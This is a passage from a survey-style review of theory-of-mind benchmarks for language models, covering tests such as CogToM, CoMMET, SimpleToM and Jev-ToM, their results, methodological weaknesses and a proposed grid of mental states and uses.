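Ma and colleagues also tried to show that a single benchmark could cover all seven categories. They built nine small tests in a grid world, a two-dimensional map where agents move between rooms and objects, and described the map and the agents' moves in text.

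The false-belief test is a version of the Sally-Anne story in which one agent moves a ball while another is behind a closed door. In the desire test, the model gets an agent's whole route and has to judge whether the agent prefers some objects to others. In the emotion test, an agent either sees or misses a morally significant event, and the model should predict an emotional reaction only if the agent saw it.

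Unlike many written tests, this design makes the model infer desires and intentions from movements.

GPT-4 correctly answered 91% of the questions about long-term intentions. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were weaker on preferences, limits on what an agent can see, missing knowledge and second-order beliefs. But GPT-4 got 17% of the questions wrong on a control task that only asked which object was closest at the end of a route, so some of its other mistakes may have come from misreading the map. With one worked example in the prompt, its error rate on the control task fell to 5%. Each task had only 100 questions, and both models are now far behind the best ones.

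### ToMBench and CogToM

ToMBench, published in 2024, uses eight tasks from psychology to test 31 abilities. Its developers wrote the multiple-choice questions from scratch, in Chinese and English, so that models would not have seen them in training. By Chen and colleagues' count, it covers every category except percepts. The questions are also fairly well spread across categories. Among the 730 English questions in Jev-ToM, 30% concern beliefs and about a quarter concern social and non-literal meaning.

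*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is broader still, with 46 paradigms, 36 sub-abilities based on ATOMS, and 8,513 entries in Chinese and English. It rewrites psychologists' tests as short scenes with four-option questions and adds four new paradigms. It includes tests that few AI researchers had used, such as the yummy-yucky and see-know tasks.

For nearly every task, the team wrote five to ten examples, and GPT-5.1 expanded these to between 75 and 150. Team members checked the results, and two graduate students then answered each question independently. If the students and GPT-5.1 disagreed, or a student reported a problem, another team member helped revise the question or dropped it.

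Tong and colleagues tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The models had to reply with only the letter of an option. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results. The Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55% overall, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%.

Scores varied greatly by category. Most scores on emotions, desires and non-literal communication were between 80% and 95%. Scores on beliefs and knowledge depended heavily on the model. The median score on percepts was only about 20%, although Tong and colleagues report that human annotators agreed on every percept question.

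Scores also varied widely within categories. Under desires, the models averaged about 95% on stories about a person with several desires but only about 60% on the yummy-yucky task. Under beliefs, scores on second-order tasks were about 15% lower than on first-order ones. Under knowledge, the models averaged over 70% when judging what a reader knows. They averaged about 50% on a new task, inspired by the tale of the blind men and the elephant, that tests whether a model understands that someone relying on one sense can get the wrong idea of an object. A model's score for "desires" or "knowledge" therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

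GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a test of hidden emotions, which children usually pass between the ages of five and seven, but only 62% on the see-know task, which they pass at three or four. Some weaker models nearly reversed the order in which children develop these abilities. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on six tasks, listed from the one children master first to the one they master last.

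Tong and colleagues also compared paradigms from earlier benchmarks with paradigms new to AI testing, averaging the accuracy of all 22 models on each question. Most questions from the older paradigms averaged between 90% and 100%, even though several of the models were weak. Many questions from the newer paradigms averaged below 60%. The older paradigms therefore no longer distinguish well between good models and better ones, and a benchmark built only from them would have missed most of the failures.

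### Do models really struggle with perception?

Tong and colleagues explain these results with Moravec's paradox: skills that come easily to small children, such as perceiving and moving, are often hard for machines, while skills people learn late are often easy for them. They argue that models have learned to imitate theory of mind from patterns in text, without the grounding in perception and bodily experience that children have. The uneven results are real, but several features of the benchmark make this explanation less certain.

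Guessing among four options would give 25%. Four of the five presentations rotate the options, so a model that always chose the first one would also get exactly 25% on those. Blind guessing therefore would not produce a median near 20%. The models seem to have favored particular wrong answers. They may have described the scene from the wrong person's viewpoint, which would support the team's explanation, but a misleading option or a flawed question could have the same effect.

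The percept score also rests on less evidence than you'd expect from the number of questions. In the Spatial Construction Task, a model has to work out what someone sees from another position. GPT-5.1 couldn't write new versions with the right structure, so Tong and colleagues took five examples and used a script to swap the objects' names. A hundred questions made this way contain only five different spatial puzzles. A model that always solved one puzzle and always failed the other four would score 20%.

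The team says this task also skipped the later stages of their usual process, which included independent answers from two students, so it is unclear how the perfect human agreement on percepts applies to it.

GPT-5.1 wrote most of the questions, and the team rechecked those on which its answers differed from people's, so questions it would get wrong were more likely to be revised or dropped. This may have raised its 96% on hidden emotions, but it can't easily explain the 62% on the see-know task, because the bias should have raised that score too. GPT-5.1's overall advantage was probably small, since Qwen3-235B did about as well.

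The see-know result is therefore more convincing evidence of a weakness than the percept result, though the task doesn't really test perception. The model reads whether somebody has looked and has to work out what that person knows. The task may also have become harder when it was adapted from the preschool version, which needs only a yes or no, because a question with four options has to require more than that.

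Finally, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which seems a particular handicap for spatial puzzles. However, Sarıtaş and colleagues report that telling ten models to think step by step lowered their average score on the English part of ToMBench by 2.1%. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length.

### CoMMET: pictures, open answers and moral judgement

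Another benchmark, *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable view of percepts. It builds on the Theory of Mind Booklet Task, a picture-book test for children that covers all seven categories and moral reasoning. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories in the same style, and a related model drew the pictures. People checked everything and had to revise about 567 of the 844 pictures. The finished benchmark has 591 stories with 1,976 questions.

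Models answer in their own words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the answers. The story continues after each answer, often with a hint about whether it was right. A story counts as correct only if every answer is right, so scores look lower than on a multiple-choice benchmark. With an average of 3.34 questions per story, a model that had an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get about 70% of the stories right.

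The next table gives results for 399 stories that a model can follow without the pictures. The story counts in brackets are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Main subject (stories) | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs (105) | 84.4% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Emotions (21) | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Desires (42) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intentions (21) | 66.7% | 76.2% | 90.5% |
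| Percepts (21) | 87.5% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Beliefs and emotions (42) | 62.5% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Beliefs and desires (21) | 25.0% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Non-literal communication with emotion (42) | 75.0% | 95.2% | 92.9% |
| Moral reasoning, beliefs and knowledge (84) | 66.7% | 69.0% | 90.5% |

GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on percepts, and even the older GPT-4o scored 85.7%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 21 stories, but chance can't explain how far they are from 20%. Models can evidently answer some questions about what others see, so CogToM's percept score probably reflects its spatial puzzles rather than the whole category.

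Pictures made a large difference. On another 69 percept stories, which required information from a picture, GPT-5.4 scored 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.9%, compared with 68.8% for people. Chen and colleagues describe a story in which a girl called Marie asks her father for "the big cookie". He can see only a small cookie and a medium one from where he stands, so he packs the medium one. Most models said that he would pack the largest. When told what he had packed and asked why, some suggested that the largest cookie was too big for a snack. The score doesn't show whether a model failed this story because it misread the picture or because it didn't account for the father seeing less than the reader does.

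The stories that combine beliefs and desires were the hardest in the table. In one of them:

1. Leo tells his mother that he wants a red race car.
2. While she is queuing he changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but the shop is noisy and she doesn't hear.
3. The cars have sold out, so she buys him a robot. She apologizes to Leo that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for.
4. Leo opens the bag, finds the robot and is surprised.

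The last question is why Leo is surprised. The right answer is that he thought his mother had heard him, so he took her apology to mean that the robots had sold out. The models' most common mistake was to say that Leo believed she didn't know he had changed his mind. She didn't know, but Leo thought she did. A model can understand each desire and each first-order belief in this story and still give the wrong answer, so testing beliefs and desires separately would not reveal the problem.

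People got only a quarter of these stories right. Chen and colleagues say that adults sometimes overthought the stories or missed details. The human sample also seems to have been very small. In six of the nine rows, the human scores are multiples of 12.5%, as they would be if people had attempted only eight stories. These results are not enough to conclude that Claude Opus 4.7 understands such situations better than adults do.

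CoMMET's stories involve all seven ATOMS categories, but the benchmark scores knowledge only as part of a group with beliefs and moral reasoning, which is outside ATOMS. A weakness in knowledge alone would therefore be hard to spot.

### Pooling nine benchmarks

Jev-ToM (Chung et al., October 2026) gives some idea of how well existing benchmarks fill each other's gaps. It combines 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks, including ToMBench, CogToM, FANToM and ToMATO, and tests 12 models on them.

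The pool is still heavily weighted towards beliefs. Eight of the nine benchmarks contribute to the belief score, with 4,178 questions. Three contribute to the emotion score, with 690 questions, and only two to the social pragmatics score, with 383. Beliefs account for about 47% of the labelled questions, excluding those about applying mental states, which happens to match their share of psychologists' research on young children. Combining benchmarks made the belief score more precise but helped the neglected categories much less, and percepts have no score of their own.

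Chung and colleagues weighted the nine benchmarks equally, so a small benchmark could affect the ranking as much as a large one. Jev led GPT-3.5 only when the score included control questions, largely because of ToMi. Without control questions, ToMi has only 96 questions, all about beliefs, but they carry as much weight as OpenToM's 2,533. GPT-3.5 answered 83.3% of the 96 correctly and Jev 50.0%. If we removed ToMi from the comparison without control questions, Jev would lead by about two percentage points instead of trailing by nearly two.

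Jev-ToM includes GPT-5.6-Luna, which is newer than the models in the CogToM paper and scored 81.5% on a selection of 2,154 English CogToM questions. This score is a poor guide to what the best models can do, because GPT-5.6-Luna is an inexpensive model and was run at a low reasoning setting. Neither Chung and colleagues nor the CogToM and CoMMET papers tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

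GPT-5.6-Luna's results do help with another question, which is whether models are generally better at some categories than others. The same model answered questions from three broad benchmarks, and one team labelled them all:

| Category | ToMBench | ToMATO | CogToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 81.7% | 80.3% | 70.7% |
| Knowledge | 51.3% | 81.0% | 66.0% |
| Goals, desires and intentions | 73.1% | 84.2% | 94.5% |
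| Emotions | 68.0% | 79.7% | 90.9% |
| Social pragmatics | 78.0% | – | 91.9% |

On CogToM, the model scored 20 points higher on emotions than on beliefs, much like the models that Tong and colleagues tested. On ToMBench it scored about 14 points lower on emotions, and on ToMATO there was almost no difference. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. Some of the variation is chance, since ToMBench contributed only 103 emotion questions, but the 34-point difference between the CogToM and ToMBench results is too large to be mostly chance.

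Other research suggests that emotion questions are not always easy. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (Arita, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gave 41 models new theory-of-mind tasks set in the art world and found that emotional or ambiguous situations tended to separate the models most clearly. CogToM's high emotion scores therefore don't show that models have mastered emotions in general. Knowledge is a more consistent weakness. It had the lowest score on both ToMBench and CogToM, though on ToMATO the model did slightly better on knowledge than on beliefs.

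## Why a covered part can still be badly measured

CogToM and ToMBench both cover emotions, but the same model can score much higher on the emotion questions in one than in the other. Coverage means only that a benchmark has questions about emotions. A model might use a shortcut to answer them, or lose marks because the answer key is wrong. It might also recognize what someone feels but not use that information.

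### The claim that theory of mind had emerged

In 2023, Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. As Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, he gave 11 models written versions of the contents and change-of-location tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. According to Sarıtaş and colleagues, Kosinski argued from this that either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to reconsider the tests.

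Hu and colleagues reject this choice using the mirror test, in which researchers put a red dot on a child's forehead and see whether the child touches the dot or reaches for the mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but the test could still work for children. A false-belief task could likewise be informative about children but much less informative about a model trained on many discussions of the task.

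Tomer Ullman, one of the three, had tested Kosinski's result in 2023 by changing small details in the stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Several models correctly said she would think it contained chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and models that had passed still said "chocolate". Shapira and colleagues then tried a wider set of tasks, found similar failures, and concluded that shallow rules of thumb could explain the models' successes. *ToMBench* (2024) calls this the "Clever Hans" phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

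But failing an altered story doesn't prove that a model lacks theory of mind. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people also did worse on such stories, though not nearly as badly as the models. A reader of the new popcorn story has to know that people can see through transparent things, which takes some understanding of materials as well as minds.

A story's wording can also mislead. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, and a model that relies on that cue will say that the engineer expects videos.

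### What newer models do with altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, two for each kind. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box himself and then labels it "nike shoes". They gave the stories to four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. Each answer earned full, half or no marks. In four of the stories the object is in plain sight, either in a transparent container or on top of something. The table shows the average marks.

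| Model | Object in plain sight (4 stories) | Other alterations (10 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 100% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 85% |
| Claude without reasoning | 0% | 70% |

Most of the old alterations therefore no longer caused much trouble. In one of the stories that still did, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase, and Adu comes home. The official answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

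de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories require the reader to picture the scene, which is harder for a language model than Ullman assumed. Claude's summary points to another explanation, that it recognized a familiar plot and missed the difference. The official answer is also debatable, since Adu might walk over to the chest before he notices the suitcase. The models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and two stories per alteration are too few for firm conclusions.

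Another team's results on a reworded version of ToMi, cited by de Haan and colleagues, are a clearer sign of a shortcut. OpenAI's o3-mini has an adjustable level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort of o3-mini | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

As o3-mini reasoned more, it went from mediocre to almost perfect on false-belief questions but made more mistakes on true-belief ones. A benchmark with only false-belief questions would show only the improvement. Some four-year-olds make a similar mistake when they say that Sally will look in the basket even though she watched the marble move. The larger o1 model did somewhat better on true beliefs as it reasoned more, but it still got only 49% right. True-belief questions are easy to write, and without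 them a high score on false beliefs is hard to trust.

### Tests that wear out

Publishing a failure can make a test less useful. Hu and colleagues describe a problem they call "training away", in which developers update a model on the examples it got wrong. They compare this to a program that answers multiplication problems from a stored table. Each time the program fails, somebody adds the missing answer, and its score rises although it still can't multiply.

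New questions solve this only briefly, because the developer of a commercial model may see them as soon as somebody runs the test on it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using openly available models that no longer change. This allows better-controlled studies, but it would leave out most of the strongest models, which people also want to know about.

Getachew and Saparov generate random stories, so nobody has to reuse old ones. They searched a large collection of web text that developers often use for training and found none of their stories' five-word sequences in it. The stories aren't unreasonably hard, since 12 students averaged 96% on them.

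Their error analysis also shows that wrong answers can have many different causes. GPT-4's most common error was to reply that it didn't have enough information. DeepSeek's R1 often ran out of space while retracing a long story, which is a length limit rather than a misunderstanding of anyone's beliefs. On second-order questions, o3-mini tended to name the first place where the characters had met. Only the last error looks like a shortcut, but all three lower a model's theory-of-mind score equally.

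### When people disagree with the answer key

Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmark tasks and recruited 117 people online, who completed 2,685 trials. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. The next table shows the four tasks closest to theory of mind.

| Task | Options | Guessing | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 2 | 50% | 82% |
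| Irony identification | 2 | 50% | 73% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33% | 68% |
| ToMBench's ambiguous stories | 4 | 25% | 53% |

Participants rated each option separately on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), and the researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's answer. Questions such as whether a remark was ironic had one slider, and the side of the midpoint the person chose was treated as the answer. Participants also rated their confidence, and many were confident in ratings near the middle. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that people often think in degrees, which an answer key can't capture.

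Having participants rate each option on a slider, instead of picking one, may have lowered their agreement with the answer key. In one Social IQa question, Jan searches her house because she is scared that a robber might be there, and the reader has to say why. Most participants gave high ratings to all three options: "be safe", "was afraid of criminals" and "secure". Someone who would choose the keyed answer, "was afraid of criminals", if allowed only one might rate it 90 and "be safe" 92, which would count as disagreeing with the key. Ying and colleagues report no comparison with people who picked a single option, so the size of any effect is unknown.

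If eight out of ten people gave the official answer to every question, agreement would be 80% even though a majority supported every answer, so 69.7% agreement doesn't mean that 30% of the answers are wrong. Several of the nine tasks, such as detecting dark humour, have little to do with theory of mind. The lowest figure, 45%, is for judging whether a remark is supportive. Ying and colleagues describe this as below chance, which they take to be 50%, but the task has three possible answers, so guessing would give 33%. The figure for ToMBench's ambiguous stories comes from only 120 trials, or about four per question.

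Some official answers look wrong. One answer key marks the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average. BigToM also has errors. De Haan and colleagues report that another team corrected it before testing models, all of which then scored above 93%. That is higher than people's 82% agreement with the original key. The models may have made fewer careless errors than online participants, or they may have had similar tendencies to the language model that wrote the stories.

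How to deal with disagreement among human participants depends on the question. The story determines where Sally will look, so anyone who disagrees has probably made a mistake. But whether Uncle Tom was rude about Kim's pie depends partly on what people consider rude. For such questions, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's, and keeping the ambiguous cases that benchmark developers often discard. They also warn that people can disagree because a question is badly worded, and that this kind of disagreement isn't evidence of how people understand minds.

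### The right answer by another method

Hu and colleagues think the argument over Kosinski's claim has lasted so long because researchers mean different things by "having" theory of mind. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others that it reaches them in the same way. Kosinski's results concern the answers, while Ullman and Shapira used altered stories to try to examine how models reach them, so both sides could be right.

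Hu and colleagues would rather test the method, so they criticize lists of abilities such as ATOMS. They argue that nobody can write a test for everything people do with theory of mind, just as nobody can check multiplication by listing every possible problem. They prefer tests that keep a principle the same and change everything else. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes then have a barrier with a hole in it. A model that has learned that characters avoid unnecessary effort should expect the character to go through the hole.

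This is a good argument against trusting a long list of similar questions, but coverage is still necessary. Researchers haven't agreed on how people infer mental states, so there is no agreed method to compare a model with yet. People might reason from a theory of how minds work, imagine what they would do themselves, or respond directly to visible cues. Developers can combine the two approaches by testing each part of theory of mind with stories that look different but depend on the same principle.

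### Deciding when to think about minds

People don't always consider what others believe. Two colleagues carrying a sofa can mostly rely on habit, while a poker player has to think about what her opponent thinks she is holding. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides theory of mind into two steps. A person first decides whether to consider mental states and how many layers to consider, and then works out what those states are. Someone who considers too few layers may miss a deception, and someone who considers too many may see malice in a friendly gesture.

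Nearly all benchmarks test only the second step, because a question such as "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" already settles the first. To demonstrate this, Wagner and colleagues took 100 questions from each of Hi-ToM and FANToM and asked models only how many layers of belief each question involved. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o was right about all the Hi-ToM questions and 92% of the FANToM ones. It did equally well without the stories, so the wording of the questions was enough.

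By contrast, GPT-4 answered only 59% of Hi-ToM's questions correctly in earlier tests. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of these benchmarks lies in the reasoning, not in deciding to think about minds. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models. Also, counting layers when asked is different from deciding to consider them. But the identical scores with and without the stories are strong evidence that the questions reveal the first step.

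### Knowing what someone thinks and not using it

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, leave out words such as "sees" and "thinks" that would prompt a model to consider minds. Each of their 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
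2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The third question requires the most, because a reader who forgets that Mary doesn't know about the mould will think she behaved oddly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the smaller and older models.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
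| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5 | 35.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0 | 40.6 | 22.3 |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The models erred systematically on behaviour, usually predicting that Mary would report mould she had no way of seeing, much as a three-year-old expects Sally to know where the marble is. Larger models, including GPT-5, scored above 95% on awareness but at least 30% lower on behaviour. The highest behaviour score was o1-preview's 84.1%.

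The awareness scores may be too high. The main character never knows the important fact, so the answer to the first question is always "no", and a model biased towards "no" would score well on it. Adding stories in which the character does know the fact, such as one where Mary notices the mould, would test for this.

The behaviour scores may understate the models' ability. A story that mentions mould and then asks whether Mary will report it implies that the mould matters, and Hu and colleagues warn about this kind of accidental hint. But people read the same wording, and Gu and colleagues report that they answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did. Three annotators also had to approve every story.

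Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly distinguish literal theory of mind (predicting what others will do) from functional theory of mind (adapting to them). In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, a model shows literal theory of mind by predicting rock and functional theory of mind by playing paper. They tested models on simple games with very simple partners and found that a model could be good at either kind and poor at the other. They conclude that existing benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only the literal kind. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

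Calling these benchmarks "broken" seems too strong. A benchmark that measures literal theory of mind works as it should if its developers claim nothing more, but its scores don't justify claiming that a model will behave sensibly around people.

### Tests in which models have to act

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Sally-Anne task so that the model plays a part like Anne's instead of reading about her. The model has to give another character a particular belief. It can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't persuade anyone through conversation. For example, it might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. Some tasks involve second-order beliefs, or combine up to three such goals. There were 120 goals, each tested in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding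 reception.

For every task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had come true and asked the models ordinary questions about it. The table, calculated from their counts, compares the two versions on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered every question | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
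| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

GPT-5 ranked last of these four models on its answers but was by far the best at acting. It was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its success varied more across settings than theirs did.

GPT-5 completed 74 tasks by acting, even though it had failed the questions about the same goals. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models as agents may help them with tasks that require acting. Another possibility is that a model can choose a simple sequence of events when it acts, while the questions are about a sequence someone else chose.

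The tasks are still much simpler than real life. The other characters go wherever the model sends them, and there is no reason to want anyone to believe anything. Slater and colleagues tested only beliefs, and a model could do fairly well by following the rule that people know what happened while they were in the room.

*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (Liang and Nakamura, 2026) also includes emotions and intentions. Its benchmark follows four characters through five connected scenes, in which one character might try to make another more hopeful without upsetting the group. People averaged 76.6% and the models 22.4%.

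The questions are all multiple choice, although Liang and Nakamura present this as a test of changing minds. The model picks a remark or a plan and never has to deal with an unexpected reply. The right answers come from storylines that a language model wrote and people checked. The models tested are also old, and one, DeepSeek-V2, scored 4.2%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. This suggests that something besides poor social understanding lowered its score.

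GPT-4o, the best of the models, scored between 62% and 77% when choosing what to say next but only between 33% and 41% on questions about what would change, why, and which longer plan would work. People did about equally well on both. In SimpleToM, models understood a mental state better than they used it, but here GPT-4o was better at choosing a helpful remark than at explaining its effects. It may have learned what supportive people usually say. If so, good social behaviour doesn't prove good theory of mind.

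### A grid of mental states and uses

Models can be good at one use of a mental state and bad at another, so a description of what a benchmark covers needs to include which uses of each mental state it tests. The next table shows part of a grid of mental states and their uses, using stories from this section and earlier ones.

| Mental state | Attribute it | Predict from it | Judge by it | Act on it |
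|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Where does Sally think the marble is? | Where will she look? | Is it silly of her to look there? | How could Anne keep her from finding out? |
| Knowledge | Does Mary know about the mould? | Will she pay? | Was paying reasonable? | What should another shopper tell her? |
| Percept | Which cookies can Marie's father see? | Which one will he pack? | Is it fair to blame him? | How can Marie make sure he packs the right one? |
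| Emotion | How does Kim feel about Tom's remark? | Will she bake for him again? | Was he unkind? | What could he say to make up for it? |

Existing benchmarks fill the grid very unevenly. Many test whether models can attribute beliefs. SimpleToM fills the first three cells for knowledge, and Slater and colleagues' tasks fill the last one for beliefs. EmoBench tests whether models can identify emotions and choose a response to them. Tests that require a model to act on what someone can see or wants are much harder to find among the benchmarks described here.

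With all seven categories and four uses, the grid has 28 cells. At 100 questions per cell, a benchmark would need 2,800 questions but only 700 stories, because one story can supply a question for each use. Using the same story for all four questions also makes the comparison between uses fairer.

The main objection to the grid is that its right-hand columns also test other abilities. Judging Tom requires a view about manners, and acting requires planning. Beaudoin and colleagues left moral reasoning out of their review for this reason. A low score in those columns could therefore reflect a weakness in these other abilities rather than in theory of mind, and developers who care only about attributing mental states can reasonably leave those columns out.

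An extra question can help locate the problem. Suppose a model predicts that Mary will report the mould, even though she doesn't know about it. Developers can ask again, this time stating that she doesn't know. If the model still gets the answer wrong, it has trouble predicting behaviour from what someone knows. If it now says that she will pay, it probably could have made the prediction all along but hadn't taken her ignorance into account.
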